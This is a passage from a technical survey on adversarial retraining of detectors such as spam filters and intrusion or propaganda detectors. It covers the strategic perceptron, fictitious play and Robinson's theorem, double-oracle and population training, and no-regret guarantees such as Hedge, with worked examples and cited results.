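Retraining on only the newest samples also makes the detector worse at catching earlier ones. In the two-tactic game, the detector catches 90% of tactic A before retraining on B and 20% afterwards. Evaders can then return to a tactic that the detector used to handle well. This is a problem in practice because some spam vocabulary does keep coming back, as Fawcett found.

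In the handwriting experiment, fitting the newest samples more closely seemed to make the problem worse. With one small correction per round, ordinary adversarial training was about as robust as the anticipating method. With two, the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training fell by about 10 points, and with three, by almost 20 in total. Each added correction brought the model closer to a full best response to the latest evasions.

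Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they continue training only on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The experiments by Balcan and colleagues don't show how badly this affects neural detectors, because their classifiers are linear. The earlier experiment on information operations doesn't show this either. Its detector missed more of the evaders it hadn't trained with, but it had never learned to catch them, so those misses weren't due to forgetting. To measure forgetting, a researcher would have to test the same detector on an old tactic before and after training it on a new one.

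### A perceptron that never stops making mistakes

A detector can also get stuck in a cycle if it makes a small correction after each mistake instead of refitting its whole model. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with the perceptron, a learning rule for linear classifiers. The paper considers people, such as job applicants, who alter their features to get a favourable decision, but its model also applies to mail filtering. A filter with weights w passes a message with features x if its score, w·x, is at least zero, so senders want a high score. The filter subtracts x from w after wrongly passing a message and adds x after wrongly blocking one.

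The perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes when nobody manipulates and some line through the origin separates the two classes with a margin (the distance from the line to the nearest message). Ahmadi and colleagues then let each sender move a message by up to 0.5 if this will get it past the filter. Their example has two spammers, at (−1, 0) and (−0.5, −1), and one legitimate sender, at (0, −1). The filter receives only the message's final position, and afterwards its true label.

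| Message arrives from | Weights | What the sender does | Verdict | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First spammer | (0, 0) | Stays put | Wrongly passed | (1, 0) |
| Legitimate sender | (1, 0) | Stays put, with a score of 0 | Correctly passed | (1, 0) |
| Second spammer | (1, 0) | Moves to (0, −1) | Wrongly passed | (1, 1) |
| Legitimate sender | (1, 1) | Can't reach the boundary, 0.71 away | Wrongly blocked | (1, 0) |

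If the second spammer and the legitimate sender keep taking turns, the last two rows repeat forever, with a mistake in each. The disguised spam has the same features as the legitimate message, so the filter subtracts (0, −1) from its weights, then adds it back. Yet the weights (1, 0.5) would classify all three senders correctly. The legitimate sender would be 0.45 from the boundary, close enough to adjust its message and pass, while both spammers would be 0.89 away, which is too far.

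Ahmadi and colleagues fix the perceptron with two changes, which require the filter to know the senders' budget α, the furthest they are willing to move:

- **A higher threshold.** After its first mistake, the filter passes a message only if w·x/‖w‖ is at least α. A sender whose original message scored zero or more can still reach this threshold.
- **Corrected samples.** Senders move no further than they need to, so a manipulated message lands exactly on the threshold. When the filter finds spam there, it moves the sample back by the full α before learning from it. The spammer may have moved less than that, but the corrected sample is still on the correct side of the ideal separator.

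The corrected perceptron makes at most (*R* + α)²/γ² mistakes, where *R* is the greatest distance of any original message from the origin and γ is the margin between the original classes. To prove this, let w\* be the ideal separator, scaled to length 1/γ. Each mistake increases w·w\* by at least 1 and ‖w‖² by at most (*R* + α)². After *M* mistakes, ‖w‖ is therefore at least *M*γ and at most (*R* + α)√*M*, which gives the bound on *M*.

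In the three-sender example, the bound is 44 mistakes, but the corrected perceptron makes only one. After wrongly passing the first spammer, it has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5. The legitimate sender is exactly 0.5 away and moves, because the model assumes that senders move when the cost and benefit are equal. Both spammers are too far away. Ahmadi and colleagues also give a version that learns an unknown budget, and another for budgets that differ between senders by up to half the margin. All these guarantees require a line that separates the original messages perfectly, which real mail may not have. They give examples without such a line in which their algorithm fails, and they leave the general problem open.

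A filter can also stop making mistakes while senders go on manipulating their messages. In *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show that the manipulation can continue indefinitely under the strategic perceptron, which also may not converge to the separator with the widest margin. Their alternative uses every corrected sample so far, not just the newest ones, and in each round chooses the separator that divides them with the widest margin.

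This method makes finitely many mistakes if the original classes have any positive margin. If the margin also exceeds the senders' budget, only finitely many senders manipulate. If, in addition, the senders are independent draws from a fixed population, the model converges with probability 1 to the separator with the widest margin, although Shen and colleagues don't establish how fast. The raised threshold lies exactly one budget beyond the separator, so when the margin is wide enough, legitimate messages already clear the threshold, spammers can't reach it, and nobody gains by manipulating. Every linear classifier leaves at least one possible sender either misclassified or manipulating if the margin is smaller than the budget. In tests on data from a lending platform and on artificial data, the method generally made fewer mistakes and provoked less manipulation than the strategic perceptron.

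### When best responses do settle

Alternating best responses can settle if they can reach a pure equilibrium. Suppose that a detector concentrating on tactic A caught 65% of tactic B instead of 30%. Concentrating on A would then be the detector's better choice against either tactic. The evader would still switch to B, because 65% is lower than the 90% catch rate for A, but the detector would have no reason to change its focus. The process would stop after that one move, with a catch rate of 65%.

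Similarly, in the linear model, if a feature has a mean of 0.8 and the budget is 0.5, the evader can lower the mean only to 0.3. A high value still indicates malice, so there is no reason to make the feature's weight negative. If every feature is this robust and has a positive weight, the evader chooses the same shifts each time, so retraining uses the same distribution and produces the same model. Features that still indicate malice after evasion therefore make retraining stable, and finding them may help designers more than another round of retraining.

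Free evasion can also produce a stable pair, though not one an operator would want. Pinot and colleagues remove the penalty on moves and consider two classes whose scores form overlapping bell curves. The adversary pushes every input as far as it can towards the boundary, including those whose classification won't change. The two curves move closer together, which raises the error rate above its level before the attack, but the best boundary between them stays where it was, so neither side has a reason to change.

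Balcan and colleagues also list several types of game in which alternating best responses are known to converge. The best known are potential games, in which a single function rises whenever either player improves its own payoff. With finitely many choices, the function can't rise forever, so eventually neither player can improve. The two-tactic game can't have such a function, because each of the four moves in its cycle improves the mover's payoff. The function would have to rise four times and still end at its starting value.

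## Retraining on the whole history of evasions

A detector retrained on its whole history is a best response to the evaders' average tactic so far, provided that each round brings the same number of malicious items and the history includes the ones the detector caught. If the evaders also respond to the average of all the models deployed so far, the two sides are following a procedure that George Brown proposed at the RAND Corporation in 1949 as a way to compute the value of a game, and published in 1951 as "fictitious play".

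Brown had the two sides take turns updating, as Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. In most later work, both sides update at the same time. Turn-taking suits detection because evaders can see a new model before they respond to it.

### Ten rounds of the two-tactic game

In the running example, the detector concentrates on A if more than 30% of past evasions used A. The evaders use A if fewer than 40% of the models so far have concentrated on A. If the share exactly equals a side's threshold, that side repeats its last choice. The last column is explained below.

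| Round | New model | Share of models on A | Evaders use | Share of evasions using A | Catch rate, new model | Catch rate, random past model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | B | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | B | 0.50 | B | 0.00 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 3 | B | 0.33 | A | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 4 | A | 0.50 | B | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | B | 0.40 | B | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 6 | B | 0.33 | A | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
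| 7 | A | 0.43 | B | 0.29 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | B | 0.38 | A | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 9 | A | 0.44 | B | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | A | 0.50 | B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The two shares move unevenly towards their equilibrium values of 0.4 and 0.3. After 100 rounds, they are 0.38 and 0.30. The deployed model never settles, but it changes less often as the history grows because each new round shifts the average less. It switches six times in the first ten rounds and seven times in the next ninety. It stays on B from round 55 to round 73, and an operator who watched only those rounds could easily think it had converged.

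### Robinson's theorem

The record of play gives lower and upper limits on the value of the game. The lower limit is the catch rate the detector could guarantee by drawing at random from its past models. The upper limit is the best catch rate any one model could achieve against the evaders' past mix of tactics. After ten rounds of the example, the limits are 0.45 and 0.48, and after 100 rounds they are 0.466 and 0.48. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that both limits converge to the value in every finite zero-sum game, whether the players take turns or move simultaneously.

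Her proof works by induction on the size of the game. She tracks the total gap, which is the gap between the two limits multiplied by the number of rounds, and divides the history into long blocks of equal length. In some blocks, at least one model or tactic is never a best response. Play there is the same as in a smaller game without that option, for which the theorem already holds, so the block adds very little to the total gap. In the other blocks, every option is a best response at some point. Every option's running total must then be close to the best one when the block ends, which keeps the total gap below a fixed multiple of the block's length, whatever happened earlier. The total gap is therefore at most a fixed amount plus a very small amount per round. Dividing by the number of rounds shows that the gap between the limits becomes as small as we like after enough rounds.

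### Deploying a mixture of past models

Robinson's theorem is about the average of the models, so it justifies deploying a random mixture of past models but doesn't justify deploying only the latest one. In the table, the newest model catches an average of 33% over the ten rounds. Against the same evaders, a provider that picked randomly from all its models so far for each message would catch 44%.

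Deploying the mixture also makes the theorem's assumption about evaders more realistic. An evader who knows the proportions and faces a randomly drawn past model does best to respond to the average of the models, as fictitious play requires. The provider has to keep its old models running, but it doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance or solve the game.

If the provider deploys only the newest model, evaders can ignore the old ones and use B whenever the current model concentrates on A, and A whenever it concentrates on B. Retraining then keeps the share of evasions using A near 30%. When the share rises above that, the new model concentrates on A and evaders switch to B; when it falls below, the reverse happens. The detector therefore concentrates on A in about 70% of rounds, catching 30% of evasions, and on B in the rest, catching 20%. The average is 27%, lower than the 30% that a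 model concentrating on A would catch if it were never retrained. On the same items that actually arrived, either model used in every round would have caught 48%.

In online learning, the study of predictors that update as data arrive, "follow the leader" means always choosing the model that would have done best on all past data. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, note that fictitious play corresponds to this rule. The rule can fail against an arbitrary adversary because it is deterministic, so anyone who knows the history can work out the next model and prepare the tactic it handles worst. In the example, the evaders could write out their whole sequence of moves in advance. The detector's shortfall against the best fixed model grows by about 0.21 per round, however much data it collects. Rules that randomise or change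 the model gradually can avoid this failure.

### How slowly the averages converge

Robinson's argument implies that with *m* models and *n* tactics, the gap between the two limits shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)) after *t* rounds, up to a constant. For the two-tactic game, this rate is 1/√*t*, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds. For ten models and ten tactics, the rate is *t*^(−1/18), and halving the guaranteed gap could take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

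Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found a game with *n* options per side in which the gap can shrink as slowly as *t*^(−1/*n*). In detection terms, the detector in this game catches everything if it concentrates on the tactic in use, and nothing otherwise. The result contradicts Samuel Karlin's 1959 conjecture that the rate is 1/√*t* in every zero-sum game. The conjecture had some support, because related learning rules achieve that rate and a continuous-time version of fictitious play achieves the faster rate of 1/*t*.

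Their example depends on breaking ties between equally good options in favor of the one that slows convergence. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argued that Karlin was probably right if a fixed rule breaks ties, and proved this for a class of games that includes their example.

Wang (2025) then refuted that version too in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, using a ten-option game that has no ties after the first round and a gap that shrinks as *t*^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors, in which fictitious play repeats each option in longer and longer runs (more than 60 rounds each by round 900). Play moves from copy to copy, and play in each copy undoes progress made in the others. Abernethy and colleagues extend this to arbitrarily slow rates. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they construct a game with (*k*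 + 1)² − 5 options per side and a gap that shrinks as *t*^(−1/*k*). Halving the gap takes about 16 times as many rounds with 20 options, and about 256 times as many with 76. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the main result in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

These are specially built games. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations on games with random payoffs and random tie-breaking were consistent with Karlin's rate. Nobody has yet characterised which games converge at that rate, so a designer can't assume it for a detector with many tactics to cover.

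Even at Karlin's rate, convergence is slow if each round is a real retraining. A provider that retrains weekly and has a gap of 0.1 after a year would need about a century to reach 0.01, and the payoffs would have to stay the same throughout. Fictitious play is more useful inside a simulation, where a designer can run thousands of rounds before deploying the detector.

### When interests are not strictly opposed

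In a general-sum game, even the averages may never settle. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, Shapley (1963) gave the classic counterexample, a game in which each player has three options. A simple game of this type has tactics A, B and C arranged in a circle. The detector earns 1 if the evaders use the tactic it concentrates on, and the evaders earn 1 if they use the next tactic round the circle. Every other payoff is 0. In equilibrium, each side chooses each tactic with probability 1/3 and earns 1/3 on average.

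Suppose both sides start on A and update simultaneously. The evaders move to B, the detector follows, the evaders move to C, and so on around the circle. The detector's first four runs last 3, 11, 31 and 73 rounds. A run this much longer than the earlier ones pulls the average well away from equilibrium again, however much history has accumulated.

The averages can't converge to the equilibrium. In each round of this cycle, exactly one side earns 1, so the two sides' average payoffs add up to 1. In fictitious play, a player's expected payoff from best responding to the opponent's average play is always at least the player's average payoff so far. The two expected payoffs must therefore add up to at least 1, but at equilibrium they would add up to 2/3.

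The starting point can affect whether play reaches equilibrium. Shapley had each player begin with a specific option, but Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, reports that random mixed starting points led to equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game of this kind. Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, proves that continuous-time fictitious play approaches equilibrium whenever one side has only two options, except in degenerate games.

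Real detection is general-sum, but false alarms and evasion costs don't by themselves cause Shapley's problem. Suppose that each model has its own false-alarm cost, whatever the evaders do, and each tactic has its own cost to the evaders, whatever the detector does. We can subtract the false-alarm cost from the detector's payoff and add it to the evaders' payoff without changing the evaders' best response, because it affects all their tactics equally. Likewise, we can credit the detector with the evaders' costs without changing its best response. The result is a zero-sum game with the same best responses, so fictitious play takes the same course and Robinson's theorem applies.

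These penalties do change the equilibrium. If using B hurts the evaders as much as an extra 0.1 on the catch rate, the detector's equilibrium probability of concentrating on A rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the evaders' mix stays the same. If, instead, concentrating on A adds 0.1 to the detector's loss through false alarms, the evaders' share of A rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the detector's probability stays at 0.4.

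The argument fails if a cost or benefit depends on both sides' choices and the two sides value it differently. For example, a missed phishing message may do far more harm per dollar of spammer profit than a missed advertisement. The two sides may also share an interest. Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* that intruders who control infected computers want the network to keep running, as its defenders do, because the intruders risk a shutdown if they cause a noticeable disruption. In these cases, the averages may still converge, but Robinson's theorem doesn't guarantee it, so a designer would have to check.

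Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also did early work on where automated retraining would lead in network intrusion detection. They found that, under favourable conditions, retraining once on evasive traffic made the same attack method largely fail, so the attacker could end up not attacking at all. But this method searched for the smallest change that would get traffic past the classifier. They argue that such an outcome is unlikely to last because real intruders can reshape their traffic almost at will, using encryption, compression and freely available protocols. They hypothesise that defences may instead end up blocking everything outside narrow, changing bands of approved traffic. They also doubt that a defender could store the huge volume of past traffic and keep retraining on all of it, and propose training methods that limit forgetting instead.

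### Adding one best response at a time

Fictitious play gives every past model equal weight, including poor early ones. The double-oracle method recomputes the weights as it goes. It maintains a small table of the models and tactics found so far and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the equilibrium of the small table.
2. For each side, search all possible choices for a best response to the other side's equilibrium mix.
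3. Add these best responses to the table, or stop if neither side can improve on its current payoff.

In the two-tactic game, suppose the table starts with only A on each side. The evaders' best response is B, so the method adds it. In the new table's equilibrium, the detector plays A and the evaders play B. The detector's best response to this is B, and adding it completes the table. The equilibrium of the full table has the detector at 0.4, the evaders at 0.3 and a catch rate of 0.48. Neither side can improve, so the method stops.

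If there are finitely many models and tactics, the method must stop, because each repetition adds at least one new option. The final mix is an equilibrium of the full game, because the search in step 2 covered every possible deviation. In the worst case, the method adds every option before it stops. The guarantee also requires exact payoffs and exact best responses. A detector with continuously adjustable weights has infinitely many possible models, so the designer may have to stop once the possible improvement is small enough.

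Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the double-oracle method to games that are too large for an exact search. They use reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response and estimate the payoffs by simulation. The designer can choose how to weight the existing population. Equilibrium weights give the double-oracle method, equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives the alternating best responses of the previous section. The weakness of PSRO is that training may fail to find a profitable response that exists, in which case the method can stop too early and appear to have converged.

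### Training against a population of evaders

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* uses a looser form of population training to detect state-backed propaganda accounts on Twitter. Its simulated evaders choose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a fixed language model writes the text. The detector reads an account's posts one at a time and, after each, waits, flags the account or clears it. It gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a false alarm, 2 for a miss and a small amount for waiting.

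The experiment has ten games. Evaders begin by copying real propaganda accounts. Before the game starts, some also train to attract engagement, and others train to evade a fixed detector. During the game, they pursue evasion, engagement or both. Combining the three starting points with the three goals gives nine games, and in the tenth the evader never adapts. The games are general-sum, most clearly when evaders want engagement, which is not part of the detector's payoff.

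The two sides train in turn. With a set probability, the evader faces a randomly chosen earlier detector instead of the current one, and the detector trains on a stored batch of an earlier evader's posts. This resembles fictitious play, but each side takes only a few steps towards a best response. The method also does not compute an equilibrium, whereas PSRO can. After the ten games, a new detector trains on the evaders from all of them, starting with the easiest to catch and gradually adding harder ones. This detector is a single model, not a random mixture of past models, so Robinson's theorem would not cover it even in a zero-sum game.

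The first section gave the miss rates of a frozen detector from a single game against freshly trained evaders. The researchers ran the same test on three other detectors, giving each fresh evader 100 rounds of reinforcement learning with evasion as its only goal. The table compares the final miss rates, averaged over five random seeds.

| Frozen detector | Evader starts as a copy of real accounts | Evader first trained for engagement | Evader first trained to evade |
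|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on archived campaigns | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Trained in a single game | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Trained on all ten games, random order | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Trained on all ten games, easy to hard | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

At worst, the population-trained detector missed 23% of accounts, while the static detector missed 81%. Its false-alarm rate in a separate test was also lower, at 10% compared with 12%, so the improvement didn't come from flagging more innocent accounts. With the same ten games in random order, the worst miss rate was 37%, so the variety of opponents seems to account for much of the improvement, but not all of it.

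The 23% is best read as a lower bound on what a determined evader could achieve, because 100 rounds may be too few. Against the static detector, fresh evaders passed a 50% miss rate on validation data within 14 to 41 rounds. Against the random-order detector, two of the three kinds passed it only after 72 and 81 rounds, although their final miss rates on the test data were lower. None passed it against the easy-to-hard detector, but the test was too short to reveal an evader that needed 150 rounds. The figures are also averages over seeds, so the most damaging evaders did better than the average.

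The test has limits that a larger budget alone would not remove. The fresh evaders that started as copies of real accounts were penalised for straying too far from their original behaviour. Removing that penalty in the earlier games raised evasion by 5 to 8 percentage points. All the evaders could vary only emotion, post type and timing, so the test doesn't cover other tactics. The detector also did not retrain on the fresh evaders, so it is unclear whether another round would have lowered the miss rate further or started a cycle.

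## What a no-regret guarantee promises a detector

Online learning offers a guarantee that covers every possible sequence of evasions, even from an opponent who knows the retraining rule, whereas a test against freshly trained evaders covers only the evaders used in the test. But the guarantee is only relative to the best single model from a given list, and that model may be poor.

### External regret

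Suppose the detector has *N* candidate models and uses one in each round. Let ℓₜ(*i*) be the loss of model *i* in round *t*, a number between 0 and 1. It could be the share of malicious items the model misses, or a weighted mix of misses and false alarms. If the detector uses model *i*ₜ in round *t*, its external regret after *T* rounds is

*R* = [ℓ₁(*i*₁) + … + ℓ_T(*i*_T)] − min over *i* of [ℓ₁(*i*) + … + ℓ_T(*i*)].

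In the two-tactic game, suppose evaders use A three times and then B, while the detector concentrates on A, B, A and B in turn. Its miss rates add up to 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.4. Concentrating on A throughout would have totaled 1.0, so the regret is 0.4.

A rule is "no-regret" if its regret per round, *R*/*T*, tends to zero or below as *T* grows, whatever the evaders do. Regret compares the rule with a detector that never changes, using the samples that actually arrived, although evaders might have sent different samples to the unchanging detector. A later section deals with that problem.

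### Hedge, step by step

The randomised weighting rule from the first section is a no-regret rule if its step size suits the number of rounds. It is known as Hedge or multiplicative weights, and a detector would run it like this:

1. Give each of the *N* models a weight of 1, and choose a step size η.
2. In each round, draw a model with probability proportional to its weight and use it.
3. When the labels arrive, compute the loss that every model would have had on the round's samples, including the models not drawn.
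4. Multiply each model's weight by e^(−η × its loss), and return to step 2.

The detector needs the labels before the next round begins, and late labels weaken the guarantee.

Hedge's expected regret is at most (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8, a bound that Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, give in a more general form. A small η makes the detector slow to find the best model, while a large one makes it overreact to single rounds. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), where the bound becomes

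√((*T*/2) ln *N*).

With 100 models and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061 and the bound is about 152, or 0.015 per round. A million models would raise the bound only to 263. A provider that doesn't know *T* in advance can shrink the step size over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a bound of √(*T* ln *N*) for this version, which is about 215 with 100 models and 10,000 rounds. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) prove a looser bound for a fixed step size and add that a tighter analysis matches the lower limit for any algorithm.

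The proof tracks the total weight of all the models:

- The total starts at *N*. In each round, it shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e^(−η × loss) under the detector's current probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, limits this factor to e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8).
- After *T* rounds, the total is therefore at most *N*e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where *L* is the detector's total expected loss.
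- The total is also at least the weight of the best model, e^(−ηL\*), where *L*\* is that model's total loss.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8. The bound holds because heavy losses for the detector would drive the total weight down, but the total can't fall below the weight of the best model.

Hedge is also a case of "follow the regularised leader". Retraining on the whole history picks the model with the lowest past loss. The regularised version instead picks the probabilities *p*(*i*) that minimise

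Σ *p*(*i*)*L*(*i*) + (1/η) Σ *p*(*i*) ln *p*(*i*),

where *L*(*i*) is model *i*'s total loss so far. The second sum penalises concentrating on a few models, so the probabilities change gradually. The solution makes *p*(*i*) proportional to e^(−ηL(i)), which is Hedge. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) defines the same update through a penalty on moving away from the previous round's probabilities. A quadratic penalty gives a close relative of the first section's small corrective steps.

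### Why the detector has to randomise

Suppose one model catches every item that uses tactic A and none that use tactic B, and another does the reverse. If the detector chooses between them deterministically, evaders who know its rule can predict each choice and make it miss every item in all *T* rounds. The model it didn't choose would have caught them all each time, so using one of the two models throughout would have caught everything in at least half of the rounds, and the regret is at least *T*/2. A detector that tosses a fair coin in each round catches half of the items on average, whatever the evaders do.

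The running example is less extreme, but no deterministic rule can avoid regret there either. Suppose the detector concentrates on A in a share *f* of the rounds, and the evaders always use the tactic it is not concentrating on. Its regret per round is 0.7(1 − *f*) relative to a model fixed on A and 0.3*f* relative to one fixed on B. The larger of the two is lowest at *f* = 0.7, where both equal 0.21. Retraining on the whole history also has a regret of 0.21 per round, so no deterministic rule does better by this measure.

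### What the evaders may see

Hedge's bound holds if evaders choose each round's items before they can learn which model the detector has drawn for that round. They may know the algorithm, all past samples and labels, every past draw, and even the current probabilities. The proof requires only that the detector's expected loss equal the average of the models' losses under those probabilities, which it does whenever the draw is independent of the evaders' choice. Drawing a model weekly breaks this condition once spammers have probed that week's model, so the provider in the first section had to draw a new one for every message. The bound is on expected loss, and bad luck can push the actual loss higher. In the example with 100 models, luck adds at most another 152 to the loss with 99% probability.

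The detector may also need more memory when evaders can see more. Hedge stores a weight for every model. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) studies learners with less memory. Against an oblivious adversary, memory that grows only as a power of the logarithms of *N* and *T* can be enough. An adaptive adversary, who sees past draws, raises the requirement to roughly √*N*, and one who also sees the current probabilities raises it to about *N*. With 10,000 candidate models, the last two requirements are about 100 and 10,000 units of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors.

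### From low regret to the value of the game

In a zero-sum game, low regret guarantees the detector nearly the value of the game, *v*. Let *q̄* be the evaders' average mix of tactics over the *T* rounds.

1. A single model used throughout would have had the same average catch rate as it has against *q̄*.
2. Against any mix, at least one model catches *v* or more. Otherwise, evaders could use that mix to hold every detector below *v*.
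3. The detector's average catch rate is at most *R*/*T* below that of the best single model, so it is at least *v* − *R*/*T*.

In the running example, with two models and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is 0.006 per round. The detector therefore catches at least 47.4% on average, even if the evaders know its probabilities in every round. A detector retrained on its whole history caught about 27% when evaders could predict the newest model.

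Hedge also benefits from evaders who play badly. If they use A in 75% of the rounds, a model concentrating on A catches 75%, and Hedge comes within 0.6 percentage points of that, whereas the equilibrium detector still catches 48%. The argument also works in general-sum games if *v* is the highest average payoff the detector can guarantee by randomising.

Now suppose that the game is zero-sum and both sides have low regret, with *r* per round for the detector and *s* for the evaders. Let *p̄* be the average of the detector's probabilities. The detector's average catch rate is at least the best model's rate against *q̄*, minus *r*. It is also at most the rate that the evaders' best tactic would allow against *p̄*, plus *s*. Therefore,

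(best model's catch rate against *q̄*) − (worst-case catch rate of *p̄*) ≤ *r* + *s*.

The left-hand side is the duality gap of the average play. As both sides' regret per round goes to zero, so does the gap, and average play approaches equilibrium. If both sides use Hedge in a game with ten models and ten tactics, about 46,000 rounds are enough to reduce the gap to 0.01. Halving the gap always takes four times as many rounds, which is far fewer than in Robinson's bound for fictitious play in a game of this size.

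These proofs do not imply that the deployed models converge. Low regret constrains only average performance over the rounds, and many no-regret rules cycle when they play each other. As with fictitious play, the guarantee covers a mixture of the models from all past rounds, not the latest model.

### When the list of models is infinite

A filter with continuously adjustable weights has infinitely many settings, so ln *N* is infinite and Hedge's bound is useless. Learning theory replaces ln *N* with measures of how flexible a class of models is.

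The VC dimension is the largest number of fixed samples that the class can label in every possible way. If samples arrive independently from one population, a finite VC dimension *d* is enough for regret of order √(*dT*). The Littlestone dimension instead lets an opponent choose each new sample after seeing the labels of the earlier ones. It is the largest number of rounds for which the opponent can choose samples so that, whatever the labels are, some model in the class fits them all.

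That detail matters even for a filter that gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it above some cut-off. Its VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off can block the lower-scoring of two messages and pass the higher-scoring one. But an opponent who controls both samples and labels can send a message with a score of 0.5 and toss a coin to decide whether it is malicious. If it is, the next message has a score of 0.25; if not, 0.75. The opponent keeps halving the range, and some cut-off always fits every label so far. Because the labels are random, any detector, even a randomised one, is wrong half the time on average. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, and the regret is about *T*/2.

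*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the best possible regret over *T* rounds is of order √(*dT*), where *d* is the Littlestone dimension. If *d* is infinite, no detector can guarantee vanishing regret per round against an unrestricted opponent. This is the case even for linear filters with a single feature.

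### Evaders with limited precision

The halving attack is hard to carry out because, after 20 rounds, the evader has to place messages within a millionth of the score range, and some of them must be legitimate messages, which spammers don't control. Smoothed analysis rules out such attacks by limiting how precisely the evader can place messages. In each round, the evader chooses a probability distribution, and the message is drawn from it at random. The distribution may not give any region more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed base distribution. At σ = 1, messages are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0, the evader gains full control.

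If σ = 0.01 and the base distribution is uniform, the evader can put at most 100 times the normal share of messages into any region. After ten halvings, less than 10% of its messages can land in the remaining range, and that limit halves with each further step.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, ask whether an evader gains anything in this setting by choosing each distribution after seeing all past samples and models. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) had reported a bound of order √(*dT* ln(*T*/σ)), where *d* is the VC dimension, for evaders who fix their distributions in advance. It also explained why the proof fails for adaptive evaders, whose samples depend on one another. Haghtalab and colleagues get around this by matching each adaptive sample with roughly 1/σ independent draws from the base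 distribution, so that the sample is almost certainly one of them. A region that contains few of the independent draws therefore almost certainly contains few of the evader's samples.

This means the detector needs only a finite list of models. It chooses the list so that every model in the class agrees with a listed one except in a tiny region, which evaders can't hit often. The resulting regret bound is of order √(*dT* ln(*T*/(*d*σ))), plus a smaller term. A lower bound nearly matches it, so the evaders' adaptivity adds very little to the detector's regret here.

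The detector needs to know the base distribution, which no mail provider knows. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) removes this requirement with an algorithm that builds its lists from the samples as they arrive. Its regret is of order √(*dT*/σ), up to logarithmic factors. For some classes no algorithm can do much better, even if one model in the class classifies everything correctly. Regret therefore grows much faster with precision, since the bound depends on 1/σ instead of log(1/σ).

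Under other restrictions on the evader, a detector may be able to learn against oblivious evaders but not adaptive ones. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) constructs such cases in a setting where the evader can be restricted to any fixed family of distributions. For linear classifiers, however, if a detector can achieve vanishing regret per round against oblivious evaders, it can also do so against adaptive ones, though perhaps more slowly.

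*Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) identifies the weakest restriction that makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable against adaptive evaders. Regions that are rare enough under some base distribution must stay rare under every distribution the evader can choose, though not necessarily in proportion. If this fails, the evader can choose among infinitely many separate regions, put a substantial share of its samples in any one of them, and run the halving attack on those regions instead of on exact scores. An evader that can always produce new kinds of sample may therefore defeat the guarantee without precise control over its scores.

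Real evaders also break the smoothness assumption when they send a million copies of one file. This does little harm, because the detector can block the copies once it has a label for the first. Evaders do damage when they send a long series of new samples, each made to fall exactly where the current models disagree.

### Guarantees for ordinary retraining

Many of these algorithms are impractical. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) extends the results to detectors that output a numerical score and incur squared error. Its method achieves nearly the best possible regret against an unknown base distribution by running Hedge over (2*T* + 1)^*T* artificial forecasters, which is about 17 trillion when *T*, the number of rounds, is ten. Chen and Yu present the method as a proof of what is possible and do not address computation.

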